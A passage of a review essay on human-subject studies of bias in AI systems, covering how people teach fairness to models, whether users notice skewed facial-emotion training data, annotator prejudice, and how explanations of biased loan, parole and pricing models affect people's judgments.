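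The researchers measured bias with an unfairness score, which was the share of the privileged group (white people or men) who received a favourable answer minus the share of the other group who did. Only people who scored at least 0.03, or three percentage points, could continue. The researchers also dropped anyone whose teacher model was less fair than they were. That left 99 people, all of Asian origin.

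Of these, 49 received the full guidance. The other 50 saw only two percentages, for example that they had predicted high incomes for 25.4% of white people and 12.2% of non-white people, and a note that closer figures were fairer. The guidance group also saw these percentages. Both groups received five rounds of advice, made 20 judgments after each round, and then made 100 final judgments.

The researchers had instructed everyone from the start to choose the same proportion of each race or sex, and offered a $7.50 bonus on top of the $10 base pay for meeting set standards of accuracy and fairness.

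### Fairer scores in both groups

Many people in both groups had a lower unfairness score at the end. Those who saw their criteria and a fairer alternative did not improve significantly more or less than those who saw two percentages.

Some of the improvement was probably chance. Suppose 37 of 100 profiles are white, and a person picks 20 without regard to race. This person will score above 0.03 more than a quarter of the time, but will average zero on later tests. In a preliminary experiment where nobody was told to be fair, about a third of people scored above 0.03, not far from what chance would produce. So some of the 99 may have had no lasting bias to correct. A group that received no advice would have shown how far scores fall on their own, but the study didn't have one.

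The guidance did affect how people thought about their judgments. Compared with people who saw only percentages, those who received guidance reported more rethinking of what fairness requires and less confidence that their last answers had been fair. They also changed more of the attributes they listed as important. In written comments, 19 of the 49 people in the guidance group named a specific bias in their own criteria, such as relying on education or job titles, compared with 3 of the 50 in the percentages group.

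That last comparison is biased in favour of the guidance, because only the guidance pointed out particular attributes. A participant who wrote about relying on education may have recognised a real habit or just repeated what the display suggested. Nisbett and Wilson's work on plausible causes gives some reason to suspect repetition. The display could also be wrong, since the student model at first had only 100 answers from which to estimate the weights of about ten attributes.

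### Why some people rejected the advice

The two groups reported similar willingness to follow the advice. In the guidance group, 21 people accepted the teacher's criteria after thinking them over, and four wanted to use them but could not work out how. Eleven rejected the criteria, usually after examining them and disagreeing. One of the eleven found it strange that the two panels coloured the same information differently, and felt pushed into using attributes they had not used in their decisions. Another did not see why the advice counted as fair. A third person still noticed that they had been judging borrowers by occupation and, when unsure, by how trustworthy someone looked.

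A participant who followed only some of the advice asked why coming from Taiwan should suggest a high income and coming from the United States a low one. The objection is reasonable, because the teacher model only has to even out the rates between white and non-white people, and it can do that by scoring people higher for a birthplace that acts as a proxy for race. Someone who thinks fairness means ignoring where people come from would see this as a new bias.

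Of the 50 people who saw only percentages, 14 opposed the rule of equalising the rates. One wrote that anyone who can afford to pay should get a favourable decision regardless of race. The group's scores still improved about as much as the guidance group's, so it seems people do not need to agree with the rule to change their answers.

### What moved the participants

Both groups saw evidence of their bias, knew the rule, could earn a bonus for following it and knew what the researchers wanted, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these influences. The rule and the bonus had not been enough to make participants meet the target in the first test, but this is weak evidence about their effect, because the researchers had selected people who missed the target.

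The percentages were easy to adjust, and many people in the comparison group simply changed how many people they chose from each race or sex. In the guidance group, most people began to favour non-white applicants or women, which Yang and colleagues warn could become discrimination against white applicants or men. People might have done this because they sincerely wanted to be fair, because they wanted the bonus, or because they hoped to please the researchers.

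An unpaid test some weeks later, on a different task, would help to distinguish these motives. But the final test used the same task and came directly after the last round of advice, and the whole procedure took 47 minutes on average. Yang and colleagues wanted people to learn to judge fairly without the program, but they did not test whether the improvement lasted.

### Equal rates and wrong labels

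The program refitted its student model after each round to update the advice. The researchers did not test how a model trained on the corrected judgments would treat new applicants, and a lower unfairness score does not guarantee a better model. The college's labeller, who accepts 50% of group A and 35% of group B, has an unfairness score of 0.15. Any of three changes would reduce it to zero.

| Change to the labels | Accepted, A and B | Labels changed | Labels wrong about who is qualified |
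|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% and 35% | 0 | 75 |
| Accept the 75 qualified Bs from North | 50% and 50% | 75 | 0 |
| Accept 75 unqualified Bs | 50% and 50% | 75 | 150 |
| Reject 75 qualified As | 35% and 35% | 75 | 150 |

Only the first change corrects the labels. A model that copies the labels would still reject every qualified B from the North district after either of the other changes. All three alter 75 of the labeller's answers, so a teacher model that uses only the number of altered answers and the gap in rates cannot identify the right change.

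In Yang and colleagues' experiment, equal rates were at least consistent with the facts, because the researchers sampled the profiles so that both groups had the same share of high earners or bad risks.

The table also suggests that guidance has an advantage the unfairness score would not measure. A labeller who sees only "50% and 35%" learns that group B is short of 75 acceptances, but not which applicants should have them, while one who sees a large penalty for the North district knows to look at applicants from there. To test this, a study would have to compare the two groups of labellers on the accuracy of their final labels as well as on their acceptance rates.

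### Teaching an AI to bargain

Yang and colleagues asked people to play landlords and credit examiners, not to teach a model. Most annotators know they are teaching one, whereas the selectors at St George's made many of their decisions before anyone thought of copying them. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis have tested whether people act differently when they know they are teaching a model.

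*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often turn down low ones.

Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from another person. The researchers counted offers of $3 or less as unfair. They told some participants that their choices would train an AI, and showed them a picture of a webcam in each round as a reminder. Participants received a bonus of 5% of their winnings from one randomly drawn round, so rejecting a $3 offer risked only 15 cents.

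In the first experiment, 110 people believed they were training an AI they would face in a later session. They accepted fewer unfair offers than the 103 people in the control group, but the two groups did not differ in how often they accepted fair offers. The reported statistics imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations on unfair offers.

These trainers might have been trying to get better offers for themselves. To test this, Treiman and colleagues told 107 people in the second experiment that only others would face the AI. This group still accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.69 standard deviations. The difference was about 0.62 for the 127 people who expected to face the AI themselves, and the two groups of trainers did not differ reliably. Both groups also accepted fewer fair offers than the control group, mainly because they rejected more offers of $4.

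The simplest reading is that people were willing to give up a little money to teach an AI to be fair to strangers. They may also have expected strangers to do the same for them. The webcam may also have influenced them, since the control group did not see it and people may follow social norms more closely when something suggests they are being watched. Larger sums might have changed their decisions, as people tend to accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake.

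*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports a later experiment in which people trained an AI that would respond to proposals, in some cases their own. They rejected unfair offers even though accepting low offers could have earned them more right away and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. Their choices fit an intuitive reaction to unfairness better than a calculation of what the AI would learn.

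### How long the change lasts, and in whom

The change can outlast the training. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. After playing the game once, people could return for another session, where the researchers told them their choices would not train an AI. Those who had been trainers the first time still behaved differently. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit, but people might also have remembered how they played before and wanted to be consistent. The result covers only one later session of the same game, so it may not apply to months of labelling.

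Whether the altered choices make better training data depends on what the developer wants the model to do. A model meant to predict how people bargain would predict too many rejections if it were trained on choices from people who knew they were training it. The same choices might improve a model meant to make offers that people consider fair.

Not every trainer will push towards fairness. Treiman warned in WashU's announcement that other people "might have different agendas". In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it racist and sexist remarks, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. A prejudiced annotator who learns that a model will copy their labels could likewise apply that prejudice more strictly.

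Mentioning to people that their choices will train an AI may have no effect on those choices. In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), *Opting In?*, most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, but most did not read how the AI would use them. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected unfair offers more often. People who choose to read such notices may already care more about fairness, which could account for part of the difference. Participants spent about as long reading a longer notice as a short one, and their behaviour changed about as much.

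A dataset collected with such a notice will therefore mix two kinds of choices, and a developer can't tell them apart from the choices alone. Treiman and colleagues urge developers to document these shifts and account for them, which would require recording whether each person had read the notice.

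## Happy and sad faces: users shown skewed training data

Most people who use an AI system never label its training data, but a developer can show them some of the training examples in the hope that they will spot any bias. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) tested whether users spot it.

### Three experiments with an emotion reader

The researchers made 12 versions of a prototype meant to recognise facial expressions and ran three online experiments with 769 participants in total. Participants saw photographs of Black and white people sorted into happy and sad. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, the researchers then asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally.

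In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. In the second, one race was missing, so a participant might see only white faces in both categories. The third experiment had five conditions: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, only white faces, only Black faces, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated.

Suppose a model learns from 100 happy white faces and 100 sad Black faces. The rule "smiling means happy" fits all 200 examples, but so does "white means happy", and a model that learns the second rule will label a smiling Black person sad. A model trained only on white faces won't learn that link, but it may misread Black faces because it has never seen one. *Biased Heritage* (2025) built both kinds of skew into training sets and concluded that preventing links between a group and an emotion may matter more than perfect balance.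 It also warns that current measures of model bias are more sensitive to such links, so they may miss some of the harm from leaving a group out.

Most participants in the three experiments reported no bias. They tended to suspect bias only when they saw the system make biased errors, such as classifying white people's expressions correctly and Black people's incorrectly. After that, they judged the system by its errors and ignored the training data.

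In *PSU study*, a local newspaper interview by Rogers, Sundar says participants did not think about race because they thought the system was simply telling happy faces from sad ones. He blames a "machine heuristic", the belief that machines are objective and do not make human mistakes. Many people who saw the biased errors still put them down to a one-time failure.

The question was about the system, not the photographs. Someone could notice that every sad face was Black and still answer that the system treated the races equally, because they did not know that a model can learn to use race to predict mood. Someone else might have wanted to see the system work before calling it biased. A clearer display would help people who overlooked the pattern, while people who saw it and thought it harmless would need an explanation of how models learn. To tell these two groups apart, researchers would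 have to ask separately what the photographs showed and what a model would learn from them.

Skews in real datasets are much harder to see than the one in the experiments. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) looked for links between emotion and demographic group in a huge public collection of web images. It found that men were linked to anger and women to happiness, but the links with race were subtle and depended on the model used to measure them. A user looking at a few dozen of those images would be unlikely to notice these skews.

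### Who notices

The third experiment recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to report racial bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. They seem to have noticed mainly the skew that portrayed their own group negatively.

In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern with image search. They showed each of 2,179 people four sets of search results: three that earlier research had identified as biased and one neutral set of trees or flowers. People from marginalised genders or sexual orientations rated the bias as more harmful than others did, but people from marginalised races did not. People who had often experienced discrimination also gave higher ratings, as did those with friends or relatives in marginalised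 groups. Familiarity with algorithms made no significant difference.

The two studies are compatible. Kingsley and colleagues treated all marginalised races as one group and showed people several kinds of bias, while the Penn State researchers compared Black and white people's reactions to pictures of Black and white people. Noticing a pattern in training data is also a different task from rating how harmful a visible result is. The studies suggest that a developer who wants users to check a dataset should recruit people from the groups it might harm and not expect one minority to spot another's problems. Black participants' tendency to miss other skews shows that even such a panel would overlook some.

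### Faces chosen and faces labelled

The labels in these experiments were reasonable, since the happy faces looked happy and the sad ones looked sad. The bias came from which faces the dataset included. Prejudiced labelling is a separate problem. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) cites evidence that people in schools are more likely to see anger in Black children than in white children. An annotator with the same tendency could label a Black child's neutral face as angry, and balancing the photographs would not correct that label.

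Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, found a way to separate the two faults. Psychologists code expressions by the movements of facial muscles, and happiness combines raised cheeks with lip corners pulled up. Chen and Joo used a program to detect these movements, then compared the labels given to men and women whose faces showed the same ones. If the labels were unbiased, they should not differ by sex among these matched faces, even if the dataset contained far more happy women than happy men.

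In a collection of 91,793 faces from the web, sex did make a difference.

| Movements detected | Men labelled happy | Women labelled happy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 17.6% | 21.5% |
| Raised cheeks only | 24.6% | 28.5% |
| Raised lip corners only | 66.3% | 77.0% |
| Both | 80.1% | 87.0% |

The gap was widest for a half-smile, which left annotators the most room for interpretation. Annotators were also more likely to label men than women "angry" for the same facial movements.

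Two collections of laboratory photographs showed no statistically significant gap, which Chen and Joo attribute to careful checking by experts. The laboratory labels may be fairer, but each collection had only about 1,000 faces, too few to establish it. In one, women who raised only the corners of their lips were labelled happy 48.7% of the time and men 38.3%, about the same gap as in photographs from the web.

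The muscle-reading program serves as an independent standard here, so its errors matter. It was about equally accurate for men and women, at 86% for cheeks and 89% for lip corners, but it could still have made different kinds of mistakes for each group. If it missed more smiles in women and falsely detected more in men, some of the gap in the table would come from the program rather than the annotators.

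A model trained on the web labels reproduced their bias. On test photographs in which 36.3% of each sex were happy, it called 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men happy. Chen and Joo then changed randomly chosen labels until men and women with the same facial movements were labeled happy equally often. A model trained on the new labels called 36.6% of the women and 36.0% of the men happy. However, they also trained this model on a balanced selection of faces, which may account for part of the improvement.

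A second remedy kept the labels unchanged and trained the model to treat men and women with the same facial movements alike. It reduced the average gap from 5.9 percentage points to 0.6 in one network and from 7.9 to 2.8 in a smaller one.

Chen and Joo found no systematic racial bias in the "happy" labels, but most of the faces were white, so the finding is weak evidence about how annotators label Black people's expressions. Other evidence on race comes from different labelling tasks. In *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning* (2023), 98 people labelled images of people of different ethnicities and sexes. Stereotypes influenced their labels, which also varied with the labeller's own demographic group.

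The psychologist Lee Cui traced racial prejudice from annotators to a model in a project described on the web page *Racial Bias in Facial Recognition*. Annotators labelled faces by race and reported how warmly they felt towards four racial groups. Cui trained one model on labels from the more prejudiced of the 953 white annotators and another on labels from the less prejudiced. The first model classified 72.7% of Black faces correctly, and the second 85.1%. Accuracy on white, East Asian and South Asian faces did not differ significantly, so general carelessness among the more prejudiced annotators is unlikely to explain the gap.

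In this comparison, each model's test labels came from the same kind of annotator as its training labels, so the lower score may partly reflect inconsistent test labels. But the models also classified computer-made blends of Black and white faces differently. The model trained on labels from more prejudiced annotators classified blends as Black at a smaller share of the Black original than the other model did.

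### Labels that are plainly wrong

Users notice bad labels when the mistakes are obvious. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) showed 430 people a website called Emotion Reader AI and told them that volunteers had labelled its training images. Half the participants then saw a sample in which every happy or sad face had the right label, while the rest saw one in which half the labels were wrong. On a seven-point scale, people rated the accuracy of the first sample 6.10 and the second 1.77.

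A user can check a wrong label by looking at one photograph, but the skew that participants missed in the later experiments is visible only across multiple photographs. Prejudiced labels on ambiguous faces, like the college's unfair rejections, are probably just as hard to spot one at a time. The 2023 experiment did not test this, because its wrong labels affected happy and sad faces alike and were not skewed by race.

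Before seeing the sample, some participants labelled three faces after being told that the system would receive their labels. Others watched a video of a crowd worker labelling, or saw a labelling feature that they could not use. Chen and Sundar expected people to trust data more when they had helped label it, but the source of the labels made no difference. The contrast between perfect and half-wrong labels may have been so strong that nothing else mattered. One group was meant to choose whether to label faces, but 96% of its members thought they had to, and every member did.

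Participants then saw either no results from the system, four correct results, or four results that were right for both white faces and wrong for both Black faces. The table shows how many points accurate labels added to trust, on a seven-point scale, by making the data seem more credible. The figures are for people who had watched the crowd worker, but the other groups showed the same pattern.

| Results shown | Belief in the system's competence | Emotional trust | Willingness to rely on it |
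|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 1.60 | 2.32 |
| All four correct | 0.66 | 1.29 | 1.78 |
| Only white faces correct | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.39 |

According to the paper's summary, credible data enhances trust "but not when the system shows bias". That exception holds only for the first column. After seeing the system fail on both Black faces, people who had seen good labels still felt warmer towards it and were more willing to follow its judgments, which Chen and Sundar recognise as a risk of overtrust. The first column may differ because they kept only five negatively worded statements for that scale, so it measured an absence of distrust, which a biased result might affect more directly.

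Seeing biased results also left the average participant neutral on whether the system was racially biased. People who saw them rated its racial bias 4.07 out of 7, much higher than the 1.70 from people who saw four correct results, but close to the scale's midpoint of 4. That caution was reasonable with so few examples. If a system makes two mistakes on four faces at random, both will fall on the two Black faces one time in six.

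Showing users training data can reassure them without telling them much. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) reports an experiment with 597 people in which signs of racial diversity among either the faces or the labellers increased trust and expectations of fairness. A diverse group of labellers can still share a bias, as the ratings of women's smiles suggest.

### Reasons to look

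Participants in quick online studies have little reason to look closely at a grid of faces. In the 2023 experiment, people earned $1.50 for about ten minutes' work. Perhaps they would have noticed the racial skew if they had spent longer or had more at stake.

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, gave people more time and a clearer task. Their 27 participants explored descriptions of the training data behind four imaginary systems. The descriptions included bar graphs of race and gender. Participants spent about half an hour on the descriptions and questionnaires, then had a long interview. On a scale from 6 to 42, the median trust score was 26.5 for systems with flawed data and 31 for systems with balanced data. Eighteen of the 27 said the demographic information had influenced them most, and 12 said it gave them a clear picture of possible biases.

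This supports the objection, but the bar graphs may not have caused the drop in trust, because the flawed datasets were also small and came with a list of known problems. The flawed data also always belonged to a system for bail decisions or facial expressions, while the balanced data belonged to one for university admissions or speech recognition. People might trust a bail algorithm less whatever its data looked like.

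Asking people to search for a bias doesn't ensure that they find it, either. *Two4Two* (2021) introduced computer-generated pictures of two kinds of imaginary animal, with biases that are hard to notice by looking through examples. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) used such pictures to test whether people could work out which features a model relied on. In the first study, 50 participants struggled to find both of the model's biases from a grid of pictures and predictions. In the second, which had 240 participants, two modern explanation methods did no better overall than the grid. However, those biases involved unfamiliar features, whereas race is familiar. A fairer test of the objection would repeat the Penn State experiments and offer some participants a reward for finding anything wrong with the data.

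The participants' lack of motivation is realistic for ordinary users. Twenty-two of Anik and Bunt's participants saw no need for such descriptions in low-stakes systems such as video recommendations, and 11 said a system's importance would affect how carefully they read them. A person trying a mood-reading app will probably behave like the participants in the face study who noticed nothing, but an auditor paid to look may notice more.

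### What a better display would show

The simplest improvement is a table of counts. The skew is much easier to notice in "Happy: 100 white, 0 Black. Sad: 0 white, 100 Black" than in 200 photographs, and a table would also reveal that a race was absent. But counts cannot show whether the fault comes from the choice of faces or the labels. Suppose two datasets each contain 100 white and 100 Black faces, and everyone is either smiling and happy or not smiling and sad. In the first, the developer chose a skewed set of faces. In the second, half of each group is smiling, but annotators tend to label white people happy and Black people sad.

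| | Skewed selection | Prejudiced labels |
|---|---|---|
| White faces labelled happy and sad | 80 and 20 | 80 and 20 |
| Black faces labelled happy and sad | 20 and 80 | 20 and 80 |
| Smiling white faces labelled happy | 80 of 80 | 50 of 50 |
| Smiling Black faces labelled happy | 20 of 20 | 20 of 50 |
| Wrong labels | 0 | 60 |

The first two rows have identical counts but need different remedies. The first developer needs more photographs of smiling Black people and unsmiling white people. If the second developer collected more photographs and gave them to the same annotators, the new labels would reflect the same prejudice.

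Paired examples would expose the second fault. A display could show a white face and a Black face with the same expression side by side, one labelled happy and the other sad. Since anyone can find one unfair pair in a large dataset, the display should also show how often the labels differ across all pairs with matching expressions, as Chen and Joo did for men and women. Measuring muscle movements is a better way to match expressions than relying on the annotators whose labels are in doubt.

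People are already persuaded by the system's performance, and error rates for each group would build on that. Four faces are too few to show a pattern, but a report of 50 mistakes on 100 Black faces and none on 100 white ones would be hard to dismiss as a one-time failure. An explanation of a single prediction cannot provide this comparison. The test labels must also come from an independent standard.

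Users may also need a sentence on what the figures mean, such as that a model trained on these faces could treat race as a sign of mood. Developers have a reason to leave that sentence out. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested displays of biased models on 818 non-experts. Displays that people understood better tended to make them perceive more bias and trust the model less. Changing a display so that people perceived less bias raised their trust slightly, even though the model was as biased as before.

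Finally, counts and error rates by race require someone to assign a race to every face. In Cui's project, the race labels were the ones that varied with the annotators' prejudice.

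## Loans, defendants and parole: explanations of a biased model

People who saw skewed photographs mostly judged the emotion reader by its mistakes. But when a model predicts whether someone will repay a loan or reoffend, users often can't recognise a mistake at the time, because the outcome may not be known for years. Developers can instead explain the model's predictions, hoping that users will notice bias or make fairer decisions. Researchers have measured both outcomes and found that explanations help users notice bias more than they help them decide fairly.

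### Four explanations of the same prediction

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 American crowd workers to judge a program that predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. The researchers trained two versions on the Compas records. In the version trained on the raw records, being Black raised the predicted odds of reoffending by about 19%. They adjusted the records to reduce racial bias before training the other version, in which being Black lowered the predicted odds by about 4%.

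Each worker saw one version of the program and one style of explanation.

| Style | What the worker saw |
|---|---|
| Influence | Plus and minus signs for the weight of every attribute, such as one plus for "African-American" and four for "18–29" |
| Demographic | The share of people in each category who had reoffended, such as 55% of Black and 40% of white defendants |
| Sensitivity | Any change to a single attribute, such as race or age, that would reverse the prediction |
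| Case | The number of people in the training data with an identical profile, and the share of them who had reoffended |

Each worker judged six defendants. For each defendant, they made their own prediction, saw the program's prediction with its explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the program had reached it. For two of the six, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction of the program trained on raw records.

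Workers rated that program less fair than the adjusted one. They also gave lower ratings to predictions that depended on race, and the gap was wider with sensitivity explanations than with influence explanations. One worker, told that a different race would have changed the result, called it "racial profiling".

A third of the workers considered race fair or neutral to use when predicting crime, and they rated the two programs about equally. The workers gave these opinions after making the six judgments, so the explanations may have influenced their answers. An explanation can show someone that race affected a prediction, but they will object only if they think it shouldn't have.

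A low rating did not always mean that a worker had noticed race. Case explanations tended to receive the lowest ratings, and workers' comments were mostly about weak evidence. One complained that the program had compared the defendant with only 22 others, of whom barely half had reoffended. The predictions that depended on race also had the lowest confidence, averaging 52%, so some workers may have objected because those predictions were close to guesses.

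Dodge and colleagues also made the problem easier to find than it would be in practice. Changing the defendant's race reversed the prediction in only 23 of about 1,000 test cases, but these made up a third of the cases each worker saw. An auditor who drew six cases at random would have about a 13% chance of seeing at least one. Where changing race would not reverse the prediction, a sensitivity explanation does not mention race, although race counts a little towards every prediction. Every influence explanation shows the plus sign beside "African-American", so an auditor with little time might do better with influence explanations, even though they provoked the weaker reaction.

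### A gender on the form, or a women's college

Participants in that experiment could see race. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared bias through a protected attribute with bias through a proxy. Its 350 participants, also American crowd workers, judged whether applicants for small online loans would repay on time.

The researchers took real loan records and assigned each applicant an invented gender, so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. One model received the applicant's gender. Another instead received the applicant's university, which for some women was a women's college. Both models learned to rate women lower, the second by giving lower ratings to applicants from women's colleges.

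Participants first judged ten profiles, five of women and five of men, before anyone had mentioned fairness. The model always predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a bar chart of how much each attribute counted for or against the applicant.

Participants then rated how fair the system was across genders on a five-point scale. When the profiles included gender, people who had seen the chart rated the system 0.89 points less fair than people who had not. They were also 33 percentage points more likely to give unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it. When the profiles included a university, the chart made no reliable difference to either answer.

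The chart gave the relevant attribute its own bar, whether the model used gender or university. But to see the bias in the university case, a participant had to know that Bryn Mawr, for example, is a women's college and realise that a penalty for attending it falls on women. Several participants took the bar as information about the college itself. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". People without the chart relied on their own impressions, such as never having heard of Kenyon College. Participants who trusted AI in general were less likely to consider the model unfair when it used university, but trust made no reliable difference when it used gender.

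Goyal and colleagues then told all the participants that the model had predicted repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women, and that the lower rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. Some of the participants who had seen universities also learned which colleges were associated with women. The rest read only a general warning about proxies, with postcodes and race as the example. Everyone then judged ten more profiles and rated the system again.

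Among people with the chart, the rating fell by 0.43 points after they learned the two rates and by 0.66 after they also learned about the colleges. Among people without the chart, it fell reliably, by 0.42 points, only when they learned both facts. Most participants could not work out the proxy from an explanation of single predictions, but many recognised the problem once someone had measured the disparity for them.

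### A dashboard for people who are not data scientists

Auditing tools measure disparities. Two of the best known, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, are for data scientists. Researchers have also built tools for people without technical training, such as FairHIL for loan applications and the Fairness Elicitation Interface for predictions about child welfare. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody had tested whether users of these simpler tools understand the measures they display.

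They tested a tool of their own, FairAware, with 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. It displays how a program suggests vacancies to 10,000 invented candidates, with biases by age, gender and language skills built into the data. For each group of candidates, the dashboard gives four measures:

- how often the group receives a suggestion, compared with the average
- the same rate as a fraction of the most favoured group's rate
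- how consistently the program treats similar candidates
- how often a suggestion would change if a sensitive attribute did

A weighted sum combines these into an overall score, and traffic-light colours mark the bad results.

Participants chose an attribute that mattered to them and named the group that suffered the most bias. Of the 70, 42 were right. Another 14 gave an unclear answer, usually naming the attribute ("gender") instead of the group ("female"). The remaining 14 were wrong, but only four of them picked the wrong group. Most of the other answers were too vague to score. Human-resources employees did no better than job seekers. Successful participants tended to be younger and to have spent longer on the task. The extra time may just reflect greater interest, in which case making people spend longer would not help.

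The participants had not learned much about the measures. After using the dashboard, their median score on a test of how it worked was 43%, and their test scores did not predict who found the right group. A user can pick out the group with the worst value on a fairness measure without knowing what the measure means. How well people thought they understood the tool correlated more strongly with their previous familiarity with fairness measures (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26).

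These measures are easy to confuse. Verheyden and colleagues write that a high ratio between two groups' rates indicates unfairness, but by their own definition the ratio is worrying when it is low, below 0.8.

In a later task, which came closer to the problem of proxies, participants had to find out which other attributes might lie behind the bias they had identified. The dashboard had a page for this, with a diagram of the links between attributes, but only ten people used it for the task. Sixteen people called the page the least helpful part of the tool. Seven called it the most helpful, and two of those seven had used it for the task.

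All participants had the dashboard, so the study can't show how much the dashboard helped. They also knew they were looking for bias, unlike the participants in the loan study during their first ten profiles. The 60% success rate is therefore an estimate for people who are told to look for bias and have a screen that scores the groups for them.

### Bidding for rooms in New York

Recognising a bias matters most if it changes what people do. In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin had crowd workers play travel agents who bid for one-night stays on a client's behalf. Each profile described an Airbnb listing in New York and gave the host's race. The agent earned half of what was left of the client's $200 or $250 budget if the bid met or exceeded the host's asking price, and nothing if it was too low. In real money, lowering a successful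 bid by $10 earned the worker an extra 2.5 cents.

Black hosts in the data asked for $135 on average, while white hosts with similar listings asked for $162. The researchers trained one model on the prices as they stood and constrained another so that its predictions differed little by race. A control group had no model. Each of the other four groups saw price predictions from one of the two models, with or without an explanation that coloured each attribute red if it raised the predicted price and blue if it lowered it. The 459 people in the analysis made ten bids with this help and then ten without it.

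Wang and colleagues measured unfairness as the difference between a person's average bids to Black and white hosts, as a share of the budget. The control group's bids were relatively even. With the more biased model, the median person's average bid to Black hosts was lower than to white hosts by 8.2% of the budget, compared with 0.4% with the constrained model.

Explanations widened the gap. Across all ten listings, the median gap was 2.3% with explanations and 1.1% without them. For two listings that were nearly identical apart from the host's race, it was 3.6% with explanations, or about $7 on a $200 budget, and zero without them. Both differences were statistically significant.

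These comparisons combine the two models, which makes the cause harder to identify. Explanations of the constrained model gave race hardly any weight, so if explanations spread a model's bias, they should do so mainly for the more biased model. There is some sign of this on the matched pair. Among people who used the more biased model, those who saw its explanations differed significantly from both groups that used the constrained model, while those who saw only its predictions did not.

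Wang and colleagues suggest that explanations led people to see the bias as a hidden pattern in the data and so to justify it. The task did contain such a pattern, since a low bid for a Black host's room was more likely to succeed than the same bid for a white host's. An agent who followed the blue highlight on "Black" might therefore have earned more, and some of the unequal treatment the study measured may have been accurate guessing about which bids would succeed.

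When the agents went back to bidding alone, the five groups no longer differed significantly. The researchers offer two possible reasons: the agents received no feedback on whether the model was right, and ten listings may have been too few to learn from. A letting agent who used such a tool every day for a year would have much more opportunity to pick up its bias. Goyal and colleagues wrongly cite this study as finding that the unfairness persisted.

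### Calling a model unfair and following it

The loan experiment measured participants' decisions as well as their opinions. For each participant, Goyal and colleagues divided the share of women accepted by the share of men accepted, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. The model's ratio was 0.67. The table shows how each kind of information changed the participants' ratio, and an asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

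| Information | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation added | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Rates disclosed, no explanation | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Rates and women's colleges disclosed, no explanation | not tested | +0.06 |
| Rates disclosed, with explanation | +0.09 | +0.10* |
| Rates and women's colleges disclosed, with explanation | not tested | +0.16* |

Explanations made decisions less fair whether or not people noticed the bias. When gender was shown, people with the chart were more likely to call the system unfair, but their acceptance rate for women was 13 percentage points lower than that of people without the chart. When universities were shown, it was seven points lower, or about one fewer woman accepted for every three participants, since each participant judged five women. Acceptance of men did not change reliably in either case.

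Indecision may explain part of this. Participants answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted "neutral" as agreement with the model. Some people who recognised the bias wrote about it and then chose "neutral", so they were counted as having followed the model.

The accuracy figures would mislead a lender. Explanations raised accuracy by four points when the model used gender and by two when it used the university. But the researchers had invented the genders, assigning them according to who repaid so that women repaid less often. They then estimated the right answers from this data, so accepting fewer women counted as greater accuracy. The original repayment records would not have been a neutral standard either, because the researchers had used them to assign the genders.

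Disclosure undid the harm among people who had the chart, but did little more. People given explanations and every disclosure made decisions about as fair as those of people given neither. Their ratio was 0.01 higher with gender and 0.03 higher with universities, and neither difference was significant. After learning of the disparity, one participant reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

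### Forty-eight parole decisions-makers and a displayed bias

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* reports a more hopeful result. Its 48 American participants, half of them Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. A red line on the chart marked the size and direction of the bias, and bars showed how much each attribute contributed to it. This explanation described a disparity across many decisions rather than the reasons for any single decision.

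The researchers built the profiles from Compas records, copying each criminal history across races and sexes so that neither race nor sex was related to reoffending. One measure of fairness was the gap between the shares of Black and white candidates each participant denied parole. The average gap was 27.1 percentage points when people decided alone, 18.8 when they saw a recommendation and 14.4 when they also saw the bias chart. Gaps between the sexes also shrank.

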